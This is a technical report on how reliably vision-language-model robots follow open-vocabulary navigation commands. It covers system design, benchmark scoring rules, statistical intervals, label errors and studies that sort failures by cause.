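# How reliable robots are at following open-vocabulary navigation instructions, and how their failures can be bounded

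## How these robots work and how their reliability is measured

In open-vocabulary navigation, a person asks in ordinary language for an object or a place, and a robot drives or walks there without having been given a list of possible requests beforehand. Usually the robot has never been in the building. It uses a camera, often a depth sensor, and an estimate of how far it has moved to work out where it can go, where the target probably is, and whether it has arrived. Older robots mostly drove to coordinates on a map that engineers had prepared. That changed with vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text together and output text or scores, so one model can compare a camera image with almost any phrase.

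Researchers study two versions of the problem. In instruction following, the person describes a route, such as "go past the stairs, turn left at the sofa, stop by the sink." In object search (ObjectNav), the person names only a type of object, and the robot has to find one. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) dates instruction following as a research task to 2018, when the first baseline ended in the right place about 20% of the time in unfamiliar buildings. Current systems do far better in simulation.

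### One command, step by step

*VLFM* (Yokoyama, Ha and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that searches for objects in response to commands such as "find the umbrella by the door". Many later systems have similar parts, and *OpenFrontier* (Padilla-Cerdio, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same idea. Both systems are modular, with separate programs for mapping, choosing where to go, recognising objects and moving that pass their results to one another.

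VLFM starts by turning the robot in a full circle. A program converts each depth image into points in space, discards those too low or too high to obstruct the robot, and projects the rest onto a flat grid. This grid, called an occupancy map, records where the robot has found obstacles and which areas of floor it has seen. Errors at this stage are geometric. Glass makes depth estimates inaccurate, and obstacles outside the height band never reach the map. The map also depends on odometry, the robot's running estimate of its own movement, so if a wheel slips, everything mapped afterwards is misplaced. Simulators supply perfect odometry unless someone adds noise. *HM3D-OVON* (Yokoyama, Ramrakhya and colleagues, 2024) added noise and found that VLFM's performance fell much more than that of the paper's own policy, which was trained end to end. The flat grid also cannot represent stairs, and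 this limitation alone caused VLFM to fail 14.6% of episodes on one benchmark.

The robot then identifies frontiers, the boundaries on the map between explored free space and unexplored space. The midpoint of each frontier is a place the robot could go next. If bad depth readings close a doorway on the map, no frontier appears there and the robot doesn't search the room behind it. When no frontiers remain and the robot hasn't found an umbrella, VLFM stops and the episode counts as a failure. OpenFrontier instead uses a trained network to pick out frontiers in the camera image, but it can also miss them. Padilla-Cerdio and colleagues show a robot passing near its target without registering a frontier that would have led it closer.

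The VLM then ranks the frontiers. VLFM uses a model called BLIP-2 to score how well the current picture matches a sentence saying that there seems to be an umbrella ahead. It writes the score onto the part of the map in view, with full weight at the centre of the picture and none at the edges. When the camera covers the same spot again, VLFM takes a weighted average of the old and new scores. Overwriting the old score instead cut success on the same benchmark from 52.5% to 44.5%, which suggests that a score from a single picture is quite noisy.

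OpenFrontier draws a letter on every frontier in the picture and asks the VLM for the probability that each one leads to the target. It then goes to the frontier with the highest utility

$$u_i = \frac{p_i\,\hat g_i}{\lVert \mathbf{x}_r - \mathbf{x}_i \rVert},$$

where $p_i$ is the VLM's probability, $\hat g_i$ is an estimate of how much unseen space lies behind the frontier, and the denominator is the straight-line distance from the robot at $\mathbf{x}_r$ to the frontier at $\mathbf{x}_i$. (A frontier on the far side of a wall therefore looks close.) Nothing in this design ensures that a $p_i$ of 0.8 means eight times in ten, and Padilla-Cerdio and colleagues got different values from different VLMs on the same picture. Mistakes in ranking mostly cost time. The robot searches the wrong room first and can still recover, unless it runs out of its 500 permitted steps.

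Recognition is less forgiving. This is where grounding happens, the linking of a word in the command to a particular thing the robot perceives. VLFM sends targets from a standard list of everyday categories, known as COCO, to a detector trained on that list, and everything else to an open-vocabulary detector that accepts free text. "Umbrella" is on the list. VLFM also takes only a category as its goal, so "by the door" falls out of the command before the search begins, and any umbrella will do. Two errors are possible from here on:

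- A false stop: the robot ends the episode at an object that is not the target, say a folded parasol.
- A false reject: the robot sees the right umbrella, judges that it is something else, and moves on.

A stricter detector makes fewer errors of the first kind but more of the second. VLFM approaches as soon as it detects the target. OpenFrontier sends the robot to a viewpoint facing the object, queries the VLM again, and approaches only if the VLM's estimated probability that the target is present is above 0.7. Under the prompt, reflections in mirrors and things behind glass count as absent. Even with this second check, false detections and running out of steps were the two most common failures on all three benchmarks that Padilla-Cerdio and colleagues ran.

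A local path planner controls the robot's movement. In simulation, VLFM uses a network trained for 2.5 billion steps to reach a given point from depth images alone. On a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, it uses the manufacturer's navigation software. Typically, failure occurs when the robot has found its target but cannot reach it because it is pressing into a corner from which every short move looks worse. OpenFrontier abandons a frontier after 15 consecutive steps that each gain less than 10 cm, but on its final approach the robot has no quick way to recognise that it is stuck and plan again. A robot's physical body can also cause failures. In *Embodied Agents Take Control*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observed a four-legged robot turn too early and wedge its rear in a doorway after its camera had cleared the opening.

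Last, VLFM issues the stop command once the nearest visible point of the umbrella is within a set radius. The command is final, so a depth error of half a metre can make an otherwise successful run fail.

A system with six stages that each work 95% of the time would work about 74% of the time if the stages' errors were independent and unrecoverable. Neither condition quite holds, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it shows why a robot can be much less reliable than its individual components.

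### Who decides what happens next

VLFM and OpenFrontier run their stages in a hand-coded order. Zhou and colleagues group navigation systems into three types of organisation, based on what controls the next step.

A trained end-to-end policy is a single network that maps what the robot has seen to its next action. The one in *HM3D-OVON* encodes the current image, the name of the goal and the previous action, feeds the last 100 such records to a transformer, and outputs a probability for each possible action, including stopping. It has no map and no list of objects that might be the goal, so an engineer who wants to know why it stopped can only examine the network's internal numbers.

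A hand-designed workflow runs frozen models, used as released, in a fixed sequence. The VLM may choose a different frontier, but this only changes a value passed to the next step, not the order of the steps. Zhou and colleagues classify systems by whether that order is fixed. DualVLN, for instance, has a slow network that picks a goal point about twice a second, a fast one that plans a path 30 times a second, and a controller that runs at 200 cycles a second. Its designers trained the networks on navigation data, but it is still a workflow because the handoff never varies.

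In the third organisation, a general model chooses its own actions. Zhou and colleagues gave commercial multimodal models two functions. One returned a single forward-facing picture. The other executed up to 50 small moves per call, each either 25 cm forward or a 15-degree turn, and also accepted the stop command. The model had no map, depth or position data and could make at most 500 moves per episode. It chose when to look, turn back and finish. The movement function returned the number of commands that had run but not whether the robot had moved, so the model could detect a blocked path only by comparing pictures.

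The robot's design determines where a check can be added to limit failures. In a workflow, a program can inspect the candidate umbrella after the robot detects it and before the robot approaches it. A general model acts through function calls, which surrounding software can examine and refuse. With an end-to-end policy, there is little to check except each action as the policy outputs it.

### What counts as success

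Almost all the published numbers come from a few benchmarks, which place a simulated robot inside three-dimensional scans of real buildings.

| Benchmark | Task | What it contains | Usual success rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2R-CE | Instruction following | Routes from the older Room-to-Room set, moved from a graph of fixed viewpoints into continuous space | Stop within 3 m of the route's end |
| RxR-CE | Instruction following | The continuous version of Room-across-Room, a larger set with instructions in several languages | Stop within 3 m of the route's end |
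| HM3D ObjectNav | Object search | 6 object categories; 2,000 validation episodes in 20 buildings | Stop within 1 m of any instance, in at most 500 steps |
| HM3D-OVON | Object search, open vocabulary | 379 object categories in 181 buildings | Stop within 1 m of any instance, in at most 500 steps |

In the original Room-to-Room setting, the robot jumped from one viewpoint to the next. The "CE" stands for continuous environments, where the robot has to move in small steps and can bump into things.

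HM3D-OVON is the closest of the four benchmarks to the subject of this report, since six categories are too few to count as an open vocabulary. It tests systems on 79 categories that occur in its training data, 50 that are near-synonyms of training categories ("sofa" where training had "couch"), and 49 that resemble nothing in training. Comparing results across these groups helps distinguish recognising words from having memorised them. The best policy that Yokoyama and colleagues trained end to end for the benchmark had a success rate 12 to 23 points lower outside the familiar categories. Some of the benchmark's conditions make the task easier. Every episode has at least one instance of the target on the starting floor, and the target always fills at least 5% of the camera's view from some spot within a metre of it. Success rates on HM3D-OVON therefore don't measure how systems handle requests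 for objects that are absent.

Success rate is the share of episodes in which the robot stops within the set distance of an accepted goal. The robot has to issue the stop itself. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, insisted on this because a robot that passes the goal without stopping has not shown that it recognised it. They also recommended measuring distance along a walkable path, so that a robot on the wrong side of a wall does not count as a success. Some researchers also report oracle success, which counts every episode in which the robot came close enough at any moment. A wide gap between the two rates suggests that the robot often gets close enough to the goal but fails to stop there.

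Scores depend considerably on the details of how success is defined. Zhou and colleagues had one volunteer steer the simulated robot through 100 HM3D episodes. The same stops scored 43% when success required a position within 10 cm of a viewpoint that the dataset's makers had marked as valid, 79% at 25 cm and 85% at 1 m. The score rose to 97% when stops with the target in view also counted, though a language model judged visibility and no human checked it. Some stops are rejected because of labeling errors. In one episode, an AI-steered robot stopped in front of a television that nobody had annotated, and the evaluator scored a failure because the nearest annotated one was over 11 m away. Papers also differ in which episodes they count. For example, Padilla-Cerdio and colleagues leave out episodes in which no path to the target exists. A difference of a few percentage points between two papers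 may therefore come from the scoring alone.

Anderson and colleagues also proposed the other standard metric, success weighted by path length (SPL):

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{S_1 e_1 + S_2 e_2 + \dots + S_N e_N}{N}, \qquad e_i = \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{d_i}{a_i}\right).$$

Here $N$ is the number of episodes, and $S_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ succeeded and 0 if it failed. The efficiency $e_i$ compares $d_i$, the length of the shortest path to the goal, with $a_i$, the length of the path the robot took. A robot scores 0.5 if it always succeeds but travels twice as far as necessary, or if it takes the shortest path in half the episodes and fails in the rest.

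That makes SPL a poor guide to reliability on its own, and it has other weaknesses. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) points out that SPL doesn't penalize turning on the spot, and that detours which would sharply lower the score on a short route matter less on a long one, so values from different datasets are not comparable. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) adds that the shortest path is often not the fastest for a real robot. The field still uses SPL, and *F2A-ObjectNav* (October 2026) treats it and success rate as the standard pair. Neither metric counts collisions, so a robot can score perfectly even if it scrapes along the walls on its way to the umbrella. Anderson and colleagues suggested reporting contacts with obstacles separately.

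### How much a number of trials can show

A success rate measured over a limited number of episodes is an estimate, and two tools are enough to interpret most of the results in this field.

The first is the Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. Given a success share $\hat p$ in $n$ independent trials, it gives the range of true success rates that fit the data reasonably well:

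$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96 \text{ for 95\% confidence.}$$

The Wilson interval does not shrink to zero width when every trial succeeds, unlike the textbook "plus or minus" formula. OpenFrontier succeeded in 7 of 10 trials on a physical robot. The Wilson interval for that result is 40% to 89%, which is compatible with a robot that fails more often than it succeeds or with a fairly good one. One of the best simulated runs in Zhou and colleagues' study succeeded in 82 of 100 episodes, which gives an interval of 73% to 88%. With samples of that size, a five-point gap between two systems could easily be due to chance.

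When a robot completes $n$ independent trials without failing, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about $3/n$. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives $p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is close to $3/n$ because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. The limit is therefore about 10% after 30 trials without a failure, 1% after 300, and 0.1% after 3,000.

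Both tools assume that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use, but robot trials often don't meet these assumptions. In the run with 82 successes, three buildings accounted for 11 of the 18 failures, and half of the failed episodes failed again in both repeat runs. Repeating 100 episodes three times shows how much the robot varies on those episodes, but it does not provide 300 independent trials, and the uncertainty about a new building is wider than the formula gives. Hand-picked tasks are even less suitable for estimating reliability. Zhou and colleagues ran 31 episodes on a physical robot and declined to treat the success rate as an estimate of performance because they had chosen the tasks themselves.

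### Neuro-symbolic designs and three kinds of bound

Testing at this scale cannot certify a very low failure rate, which is one reason to build limits into the design. Many of the proposals are called neuro-symbolic, a loosely used term for any system that combines learned perception or language models with explicit symbols such as graphs, rules or logical formulas. VLFM qualifies under a broad definition, since a hand-written rule switches it from exploring to approaching. A more typical example is a robot that keeps a scene graph, which is a map of objects, rooms and the relations between them. For the umbrella command, the graph would have an entry for the umbrella, another for the door and a link between them marked "near", and an ordinary program would search for an umbrella with such a link. Software can inspect and test these symbols more easily than the inside of a neural network.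 But a network still produces the label "umbrella", and if that label is wrong, the program can reason correctly from the graph and still choose the wrong object.

A bound is a stated limit on how often or how badly something goes wrong, together with the assumptions under which that limit holds. The bounds available for these robots limit quite different things, and none of them implies the others.

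A logical bound guarantees that every plan the robot accepts obeys a formula. If the owner adds "check the hall before the kitchen, and never go into the bedroom", a translator turns this into linear temporal logic, a formal language for order and avoidance, and a planner rejects any route that breaks the formula. The guarantee is absolute, but only for routes on the robot's map. If the map labels the bedroom as a study, the robot can enter it without breaking the formula.

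A statistical bound limits how often a robot makes an error. For example, a robot asked to find a particular umbrella could list every object that might be the right one instead of choosing one. A method such as conformal prediction would set the cut-off so that the list omits the right umbrella in at most 5% of requests. This limit holds on average over many requests, and only while they resemble the data used to set the cut-off. It does not guarantee that the list for any particular request is correct, and it may no longer hold if the robot is moved from a flat to a warehouse.

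A physical bound limits where the robot's body can go but doesn't ensure that it stops at the right umbrella. For example, a controller might override any command from the language model that would bring the base within half a metre of the top of the stairs. This depends on the robot locating the edge correctly and on its brakes working as the controller's model assumes.

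## Success rates in simulation benchmarks

The broadest current set of success rates comes from Zhou and colleagues, whose paper, revised in October 2026, covers fourteen general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba. Each model used the camera and movement functions described above, and in object search it could also tilt the camera. The researchers gave the models a short briefing and no navigation training. An episode ended when the model stopped, used up its 500 movements or hit a time limit of about 40 minutes.

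Every model was tested on the same 100 episodes per benchmark. For R2R-CE, these came from a sample used by earlier researchers. For the other benchmarks, Zhou and colleagues spread the episodes across the buildings and selected them by applying a fixed formula to each episode's identifier, to prevent cherry-picking. One human tester per benchmark steered the robot through the same episodes with the same view and controls as the models.

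The table gives success rates in percent. HM3D v1 and v2 are two editions of the six-category search task, and MP3D is a search task with 21 categories in an older collection of scans. For models, the R2R-CE figures are means of three runs with standard deviations, and the other figures come from single runs. The last row gives the best published results among the trained systems listed in the study. These results come from Robostral Navigate on R2R-CE, Qwen-RobotNav on RxR-CE and VLingNav on all three search tasks.

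| | R2R-CE | RxR-CE | HM3D v1 | HM3D v2 | MP3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human tester | 94 | 83 | 85 | 89 | 71 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.0 ± 1.7 | 79 | 78 | 87 | 63 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.3 ± 3.5 | 74 | 80 | 88 | 69 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.7 ± 4.7 | 89 | 81 | 91 | 66 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 75.0 ± 1.0 | 83 | 74 | 89 | 62 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38.0 ± 2.0 | 29 | 53 | 68 | 41 |
| Best published trained system | about 77 | 76.5 | 79.1 | 83.0 | 58.9 |

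On R2R-CE, the best model succeeded in 83 of 100 runs, which gives a Wilson interval of about 74% to 89%. The human tester's 94 successes give an interval of about 88% to 97%. The two intervals barely overlap, so the gap between the model and that tester is probably real. The best trained system's 77% is well inside the model's interval, so the claim that general models have overtaken trained ones at following routes is less certain than it looks from the table. GPT-6 Astra's six-point lead over the human tester on RxR-CE could easily be due to chance. Each benchmark had only one human tester, so the human row doesn't measure how well people in general perform.

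The last row calls for further caution because developers of the trained systems ran them on the full validation sets, with their own sensors and settings. Robostral Navigate, for instance, predicts waypoints and relies on the simulator's path planner to move between them. Stopping rules for object search also differ. Zhou and colleagues accept a stop within 1 m of an approved viewpoint, while the original HM3D evaluator allows only 0.1 m. Under the 0.1 m rule, the human tester's score on HM3D v2 falls from 89% to 55%. If the trained system that scored 83% was tested under a rule close to the stricter one, it may be the better searcher, so the search columns don't show which kind of system is better.

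### The same controls, from 38% to 83%

Since the interface stays the same, most of the difference between 38% and 83% on R2R-CE must come from the models. Even models from the same company differ widely, with Claude Haiku 5.5 scoring 49.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 scoring 82.3%. Whether a language model can steer a robot at close to human level therefore depends on the model.

The settings also affect scores, though less. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the vendors' agent software with a small open-source program, the changes in twelve models' scores ranged from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 8. Claude Fable 5 scored 78% in a single run at its maximum reasoning effort, up from a mean of 68.3%, but GPT-5.6 fell from 60% to 55% when the researchers raised its effort inside the open-source program. Qwen 3.8 Max reached the limit on calls or time in 21% of its episodes, and Zhou and colleagues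 attribute many of the timeouts to an unstable connection to the vendor's servers. A robot that depends on a remote model would also be vulnerable to connection problems.

Results also vary between repeated runs of the same model. GPT-6 Astra's three R2R-CE runs had a standard deviation of 4.7, with about nine points between the best and worst, even though the episodes were identical. GPT-6.1 Sol had nearly the same mean but varied by only about a point. The RxR-CE and search columns report one run per model, so the variation in each of those scores is unknown.

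Scores of this kind go out of date quickly. In October 2025, the best configuration in *LaViRA* (2025), a workflow built on frozen models, reached 38.3% on a 100-episode R2R-CE sample, then a record for systems without navigation training. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Uni-LaViRA* that its successor had reached 60.7% by May 2026. Newer models also finish sooner. Between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the median time per episode fell from 3.8 minutes to 66 seconds, while success rose by almost 12 percentage points.

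### Stops that the scorer rejects

Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 78% of the HM3D v1 episodes under the ordinary rule and in 93% under a more generous one, which Zhou and colleagues call visibility-adjusted success. The gap comes from how the evaluation program decides that a robot has arrived. The program stores a list of labelled objects, each with a set of approved viewpoints around it. It measures the walking distance from the robot's final position to the nearest approved viewpoint, without analysing what the camera shows.

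A good stop therefore counts as a failure if it is at an object that nobody labelled, like the television in the previous section, or beside a labelled object but too far from its approved viewpoints. In one MP3D episode, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped beside a kitchen island with the sink in view. The episode counted as a failure because the approved viewpoints were all along other sides of the island, the nearest a 1.61 m walk away.

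To compute the adjusted rate, Zhou and colleagues took the stops that were more than 1 m from any approved viewpoint and had Claude Opus 5.5 judge whether the target appeared in any of the last three pictures before the stop. The judge received the target's name and the pictures, but no map and no indication of which model was steering. Out of 953 stops, it found the target in 699, found no target in 129 and was unsure about 125, which still counted as failures. On MP3D, the correction raises GPT-6 Astra's score from 66% to 89% and the human tester's from 71% to 85%. A person can easily recognise a target such as a sink, so the human tester's 14-point gain probably means that many of the original failures came from faulty labels. On HM3D v2, the same correction adds only 4 points to each score.

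The adjusted rule, however, can credit a robot that saw the target without reaching it. The robot may have glimpsed a bed through a doorway from across the corridor, or had the target in view two pictures earlier and then turned away. Any visible instance counts, even if the robot stopped because of something else in the room. A person who wants the robot to fetch an object or wait beside it would call such a stop a failure. Claude Opus 5.5 was also grading its own runs, though it did not know this. The ordinary rate is probably too low and the adjusted rate too high, so the share of useful arrivals for Fable 5.1 on HM3D v1 is probably between 78% and 93%.

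In *StopWatch*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied a trained policy that came within 0.25 m of its goal in 76% of episodes but succeeded in only 52%, mostly because it moved past the goal without stopping.

### From six categories to hundreds

All the search scores so far come from tests with short lists of everyday objects. Zhou and colleagues did not test on HM3D-OVON, so their results show little about requests for unusual objects. According to *EffiNav* (2026), the six-category task mainly tests movement through a building, with targets such as "bed" and "TV monitor", while HM3D-OVON also tests language because its categories include both "table lamp" and "lamp table".

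Scores drop when the same system moves from HM3D v2 to HM3D-OVON. DRIVE-Nav groups frontiers into a few lasting directions and has a VLM check each candidate object over several pictures. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that it scores 72.4% on HM3D v2 and 50.2% on HM3D-OVON. Ding and colleagues report 77.7% and 60.0% for Uni-LaViRA.

HM3D-OVON separates familiar from unfamiliar test categories by comparing their names with those in the training data. Yokoyama and colleagues used a language model to compute the similarity. Categories with a close match became the near-synonym group, and those whose best match scored below 0.68 became the unfamiliar group. Most papers report only the unfamiliar group, which has 3,000 episodes.

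The 2024 baselines are outdated, but they show why the targets were divided into three groups. DAgRL, trained end to end by imitation and then by trial and error, did well on familiar names and badly on new ones. VLFM, built from frozen models, did about equally well on all three groups. A hybrid of the two approaches, in which DAgRL explored until an open-vocabulary detector found the target, did slightly better than both. The 2026 entries in the table below are Qwen-RobotNav, DRIVE-Nav, the *StopWatch* system and SuperNav. Qwen-RobotNav is a trained navigation model, and its figures come from the *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026). In the *StopWatch* system, one network describes what is in view and how far away the target is, and a second chooses the movement. In SuperNav (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, *SuperNav*, 2026), a general model selects a spot in the picture and a separate program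 drives the robot there.

| System | Year | Familiar | Near-synonyms | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgRL | 2024 | 41.3 | 29.4 | 18.3 |
| VLFM | 2024 | 35.2 | 32.4 | 35.2 |
| DAgRL with detector | 2024 | 38.5 | 39.0 | 37.1 |
| Qwen-RobotNav (4B) | 2026 | 57.7 | 60.1 | 53.1 |
| DRIVE-Nav | 2026 | – | – | 50.2 |
| StopWatch, official scoring | 2026 | 60.4 | – | 53.9 |
| StopWatch, corrected scoring | 2026 | 77.6 | – | 69.6 |
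| SuperNav, 120 episodes | 2026 | – | – | 68.3 |

SuperNav has the highest score under an uncorrected rule. It scores 68.3% when stops within 0.25 m of an approved viewpoint count as successes, and 73.3% when the limit is 1 m. Both figures come from 120 episodes, so the Wilson interval for the 68.3% is 60% to 76%. SuperNav's driving program also had access to the simulator's own depth, position and floor geometry. Uni-LaViRA is next at 60.0%. Ding and colleagues evaluate on a 100-episode subset, and if the OVON figure comes from one, its interval is 50% to 69%. DRIVE-Nav's 50.2% covers all 3,000 episodes, which puts the sampling error under two points either way. Over two years, success on unfamiliar categories has risen from about 37% to somewhere between 50% and 70%, with the better-supported figures near the bottom of that range.

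The drop in success on unfamiliar categories has shrunk more clearly. DAgRL lost 23 points between familiar and unfamiliar categories, while Qwen-RobotNav loses under 5 and the StopWatch system between 6 and 8. The distinction means less for a general model not trained on the benchmark, since its developers probably trained it on text and pictures containing all of the category names.

Some of the remaining failures come from the benchmark rather than the robots. Liu and colleagues checked the unfamiliar-category episodes by hand and removed 23%, because a visible target had no label or a label named the wrong thing. They also found that the evaluator gave credit only for the exact name, so a robot sent to find a couch failed if it stopped at one labelled "sofa". After they merged 2,408 raw labels into 540 classes and rescored everything, their own system's success rate rose from 53.9% to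 69.6%, and VLFM's rose from 39.0% to 52.8%.

They then gave their movement network the true contents of each image and the true distance to the target. It scored 91.6% under the corrected rules but only 72.6% under the official ones. Under the official rules, then, a robot that almost never misjudges its target would still appear to fail more than a quarter of the time. SuperNav's 68.3% is surprisingly close to 72.6%, which may mean that its 120 episodes were easier than the full set.

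The correction also narrows the gap between the two tasks for the StopWatch system. Under official scoring, it does 29 points worse on unfamiliar categories than on the six everyday ones (53.9% against 83.0%). Under corrected scoring, the difference is 14 points (69.6% against 83.6%). Bad labels therefore accounted for about half of this system's apparent drop in performance with an open vocabulary. Liu and colleagues did the audit themselves and their system scored highest, so an independent audit would be useful, but they applied the same rules to every system, and not all scores rose. On the six-category task, the trained policy Uni-NaVid fell from 62.5% to 49.0% because the corrected rule requires the target to be clearly visible from where the robot stops.

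Comparisons across papers are rough even without label errors. *RTNav* (2026) allowed different distances from the target on each benchmark, with 0.10 m on HM3D v1, 0.20 m on v2 and 0.25 m on HM3D-OVON. Rerunning a published system can also change its score. VLFM rose from 35.2% on unfamiliar categories in the 2024 paper to 39.0% when Liu and colleagues ran it with official scoring, while Uni-NaVid fell from a published 39.5% to 32.1%. Systems also receive different inputs. *LocalNav* (2026) reports 41.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro choosing where to go, but its robot had a semantic sensor, which in simulation supplies object names directly.

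### What these scores leave out

A high score on a public benchmark may partly reflect memorisation. The scans behind R2R-CE date from 2017 and the benchmark itself from 2020, and Zhou and colleagues could not establish whether any vendor had trained its models on the test episodes. Testing on new episodes partly checks for this. Zhang and colleagues wrote 150 single-object tasks in a different collection of indoor scenes, and SuperNav, running on GPT-5.6 Terra, completed 78% of them, which is hard to explain by memorised routes. The success rate fell to 68% when a learned controller replaced the simulator's geometry, and to 34% when the tasks asked for two to five objects in a fixed order. The 34% is roughly the rate expected if the robot had to succeed four or five times in a row.

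Success rates also depend on which buildings are used for testing, so a benchmark score may not hold in a buyer's home, which is outside the collection. LightNav-0, the strongest earlier system in Liu and colleagues' comparison, found 80.6% of its targets in the six-category HM3D task and 59.9% in a six-category task set in HSSD, a collection of computer-made homes. Corrected scoring narrows the drop from about 21 points to 15, so labels account for only part of it.

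Benchmarks attach no cost to a wrong stop. An episode scores zero whether the robot stands confidently at the wrong door or wanders until its steps run out. Suppose a robot believes with probability $p$ that it has arrived. If a correct stop earns 1 and a wrong stop costs $c$, stopping beats giving up only when

$$p - c\,(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{that is, when } p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

The benchmarks set the penalty for a wrong stop to zero ($c = 0$), so a robot loses nothing by guessing. If a wrong stop lost four times as many points as a right one gained, the robot should stop only when it is more than 80% sure. In the Claude Opus 5.5 run that Zhou and colleagues examined, all 18 failures on R2R-CE ended with the model choosing to stop, which was sensible under the benchmark's scoring but might not be in a hospital corridor. Tuning a robot for these scores gives it no incentive to learn when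 to give up or ask for help, and two systems with equal success rates can differ greatly in how often they claim to have arrived when they haven't.

The scanned buildings are also static. No people walk through them, and doors and furniture stay where they were during the scan. None of the scores above was measured in a dynamic scene, which Gao and colleagues leave to future work.

Neither standard metric counts collisions, and some simulator settings let a robot that hits a wall slide along it, so the robot can steer by bumping into things. *RTNav* turned sliding off for all its benchmarks, so a blocked robot stays where it is and wastes the step.

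## Studies that sort failures by cause

A success rate shows how often a robot fails but not why. Some researchers therefore review the failed episodes and assign each one a cause. They have studied very different systems and disagree about which cause matters most, partly because they sorted the failures differently.

The category names vary from study to study, but nearly all of the categories fit one of six causes:

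- False stop: the robot stops at the wrong object. The equivalent in instruction following is a wrong referent, where the robot takes the wrong door, staircase or corridor for the one in the instruction.
- False reject: the target is in view, but the robot moves on.
- Failed search: the target never comes into view before the robot gives up or runs out of steps.
- Misplaced stop: the robot has the right target or route but stops too early, too late or on the wrong side.
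- Movement failure: the robot has a sensible destination and cannot get there because of stairs, a blocked doorway or a planner stuck in a corner. Physical robots add slipping feet and bodies longer than the camera can see.
- Scoring error: the robot stops in a reasonable place and the benchmark records a failure.

### Where object searches fail

*BeliefMapNav* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a modular system that divides a building into small cubes and estimates how likely the target is to be in each. This is a different group from the one that tested the fourteen general models. The system succeeded in 61.4% of 2,000 HM3D episodes. Detector errors caused 48.32% of the failures. In 36.78% the target was on another floor, and in 12.82% it was on the same floor but the robot didn't find it. In most of the remaining 2%, the robot either ran out of steps or could not reach a target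 it had detected.

The BeliefMapNav paper doesn't report who sorted the failures or how many they sorted. The success rate implies 772 failures, and the percentages match 373, 284, 99 and 16 out of 772 almost exactly, so the analysis probably covered all of them. The detector category combines false stops with false rejects, so it doesn't show whether the detector was too lenient or too strict. BeliefMapNav also had GPT-4o confirm each detection, so the detector errors are those that remained after a second check.

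*Decide Before You Move* (Feng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents PreNav, which starts with a map that shows walls and large furniture but not smaller objects. A language model scores how useful each type of furniture is for finding the target, and a second network draws a search route past the promising pieces. The robot follows the route until a detector called Mask R-CNN reports the target. In 600 episodes covering six types of target in five scanned buildings, PreNav succeeded 422 times (70.3%).

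A fixed rule sorted PreNav's episodes by whether a labelled instance of the target lay within 1 m of the robot's last estimate of the target's position. In 115 episodes, no instance was that close or the robot had no usable estimate, and 72 of these ended in a false stop. In another 30, the robot never detected a target. By subtraction, in the other 34 failures the robot had located a real target but stopped in the wrong place. Feng and colleagues conclude that detection limits the system more than the search route does. They may understate this, since a robot that looked at the target without recognising it would also count as "never detected".

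The oldest of these analyses, by Yokoyama and colleagues in 2024, covers DAgRL, their end-to-end policy for HM3D-OVON. The robot saw the target but ignored it until time ran out in 2.6% of cases with familiar target names, 8.6% with near-synonyms and 16.8% with unfamiliar names. It reached the target but left again and stopped somewhere else in 2.2%, 11.4% and 17.8% of cases, respectively. Together, these two kinds of false reject rose from about 5% with familiar names to about 35% with unfamiliar ones. Failures to see the target at all stayed between 16.8% and 20.5%. The policy could explore about as well for an unfamiliar name as for a familiar one, but it often didn't recognise what the unfamiliar name referred to.

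False stops were rare in the newest analysis, in which Zhou and colleagues examined 126 failures by Claude Opus 5.5, using one run per benchmark. The failures came from 300 object searches (63 failures), 200 instruction-following episodes (44) and a question-answering task (19). In 39 of the 63 failed searches, the target was visible in the robot's last pictures. Another 16 searches were unfinished, five ended at a wrong target, two had unreachable goals, and one involved an object whose category was debatable. A model helped to sort the failures, and no person independently checked the results.

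The table converts all four analyses to failures per 100 episodes, because a cause's share of failures doesn't show how often it occurs without the failure rate. It treats Yokoyama and colleagues' percentages as shares of all episodes. If they were shares of failures, the named causes would cover well under half of the failures on familiar categories.

| Per 100 episodes | DAgRL, unfamiliar names (2024) | BeliefMapNav (2025) | PreNav (2026) | Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) |
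|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 18.3 | 61.4 | 70.3 | 79.0 |
| Wrong object | 17 to 21 | 18.7, including false rejects | 19.0 | 1.7 |
| False reject | 34.6 | – | – | – |
| Failed search | 20.5 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Target on another floor | ruled out | 14.2 | – | – |
| Misplaced stop | – | – | 5.7 | – |
| Target visible, stop rejected | – | – | – | 13.0 |
| Other | 6 to 10 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.0 |

A dash means that the study had no such category, not that such failures never happened.

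### Where robots lose the route

The two most common causes of Claude Opus 5.5's 44 instruction-following failures were a wrong target or route and a wrong stopping place, with 15 failures each. Seven more were unfinished searches, and seven involved blocked movement or other obstacles. The 95% Wilson interval for 15 out of 44 is 22% to 49%, so either of the leading causes could easily come out well ahead in a second sample of episodes.

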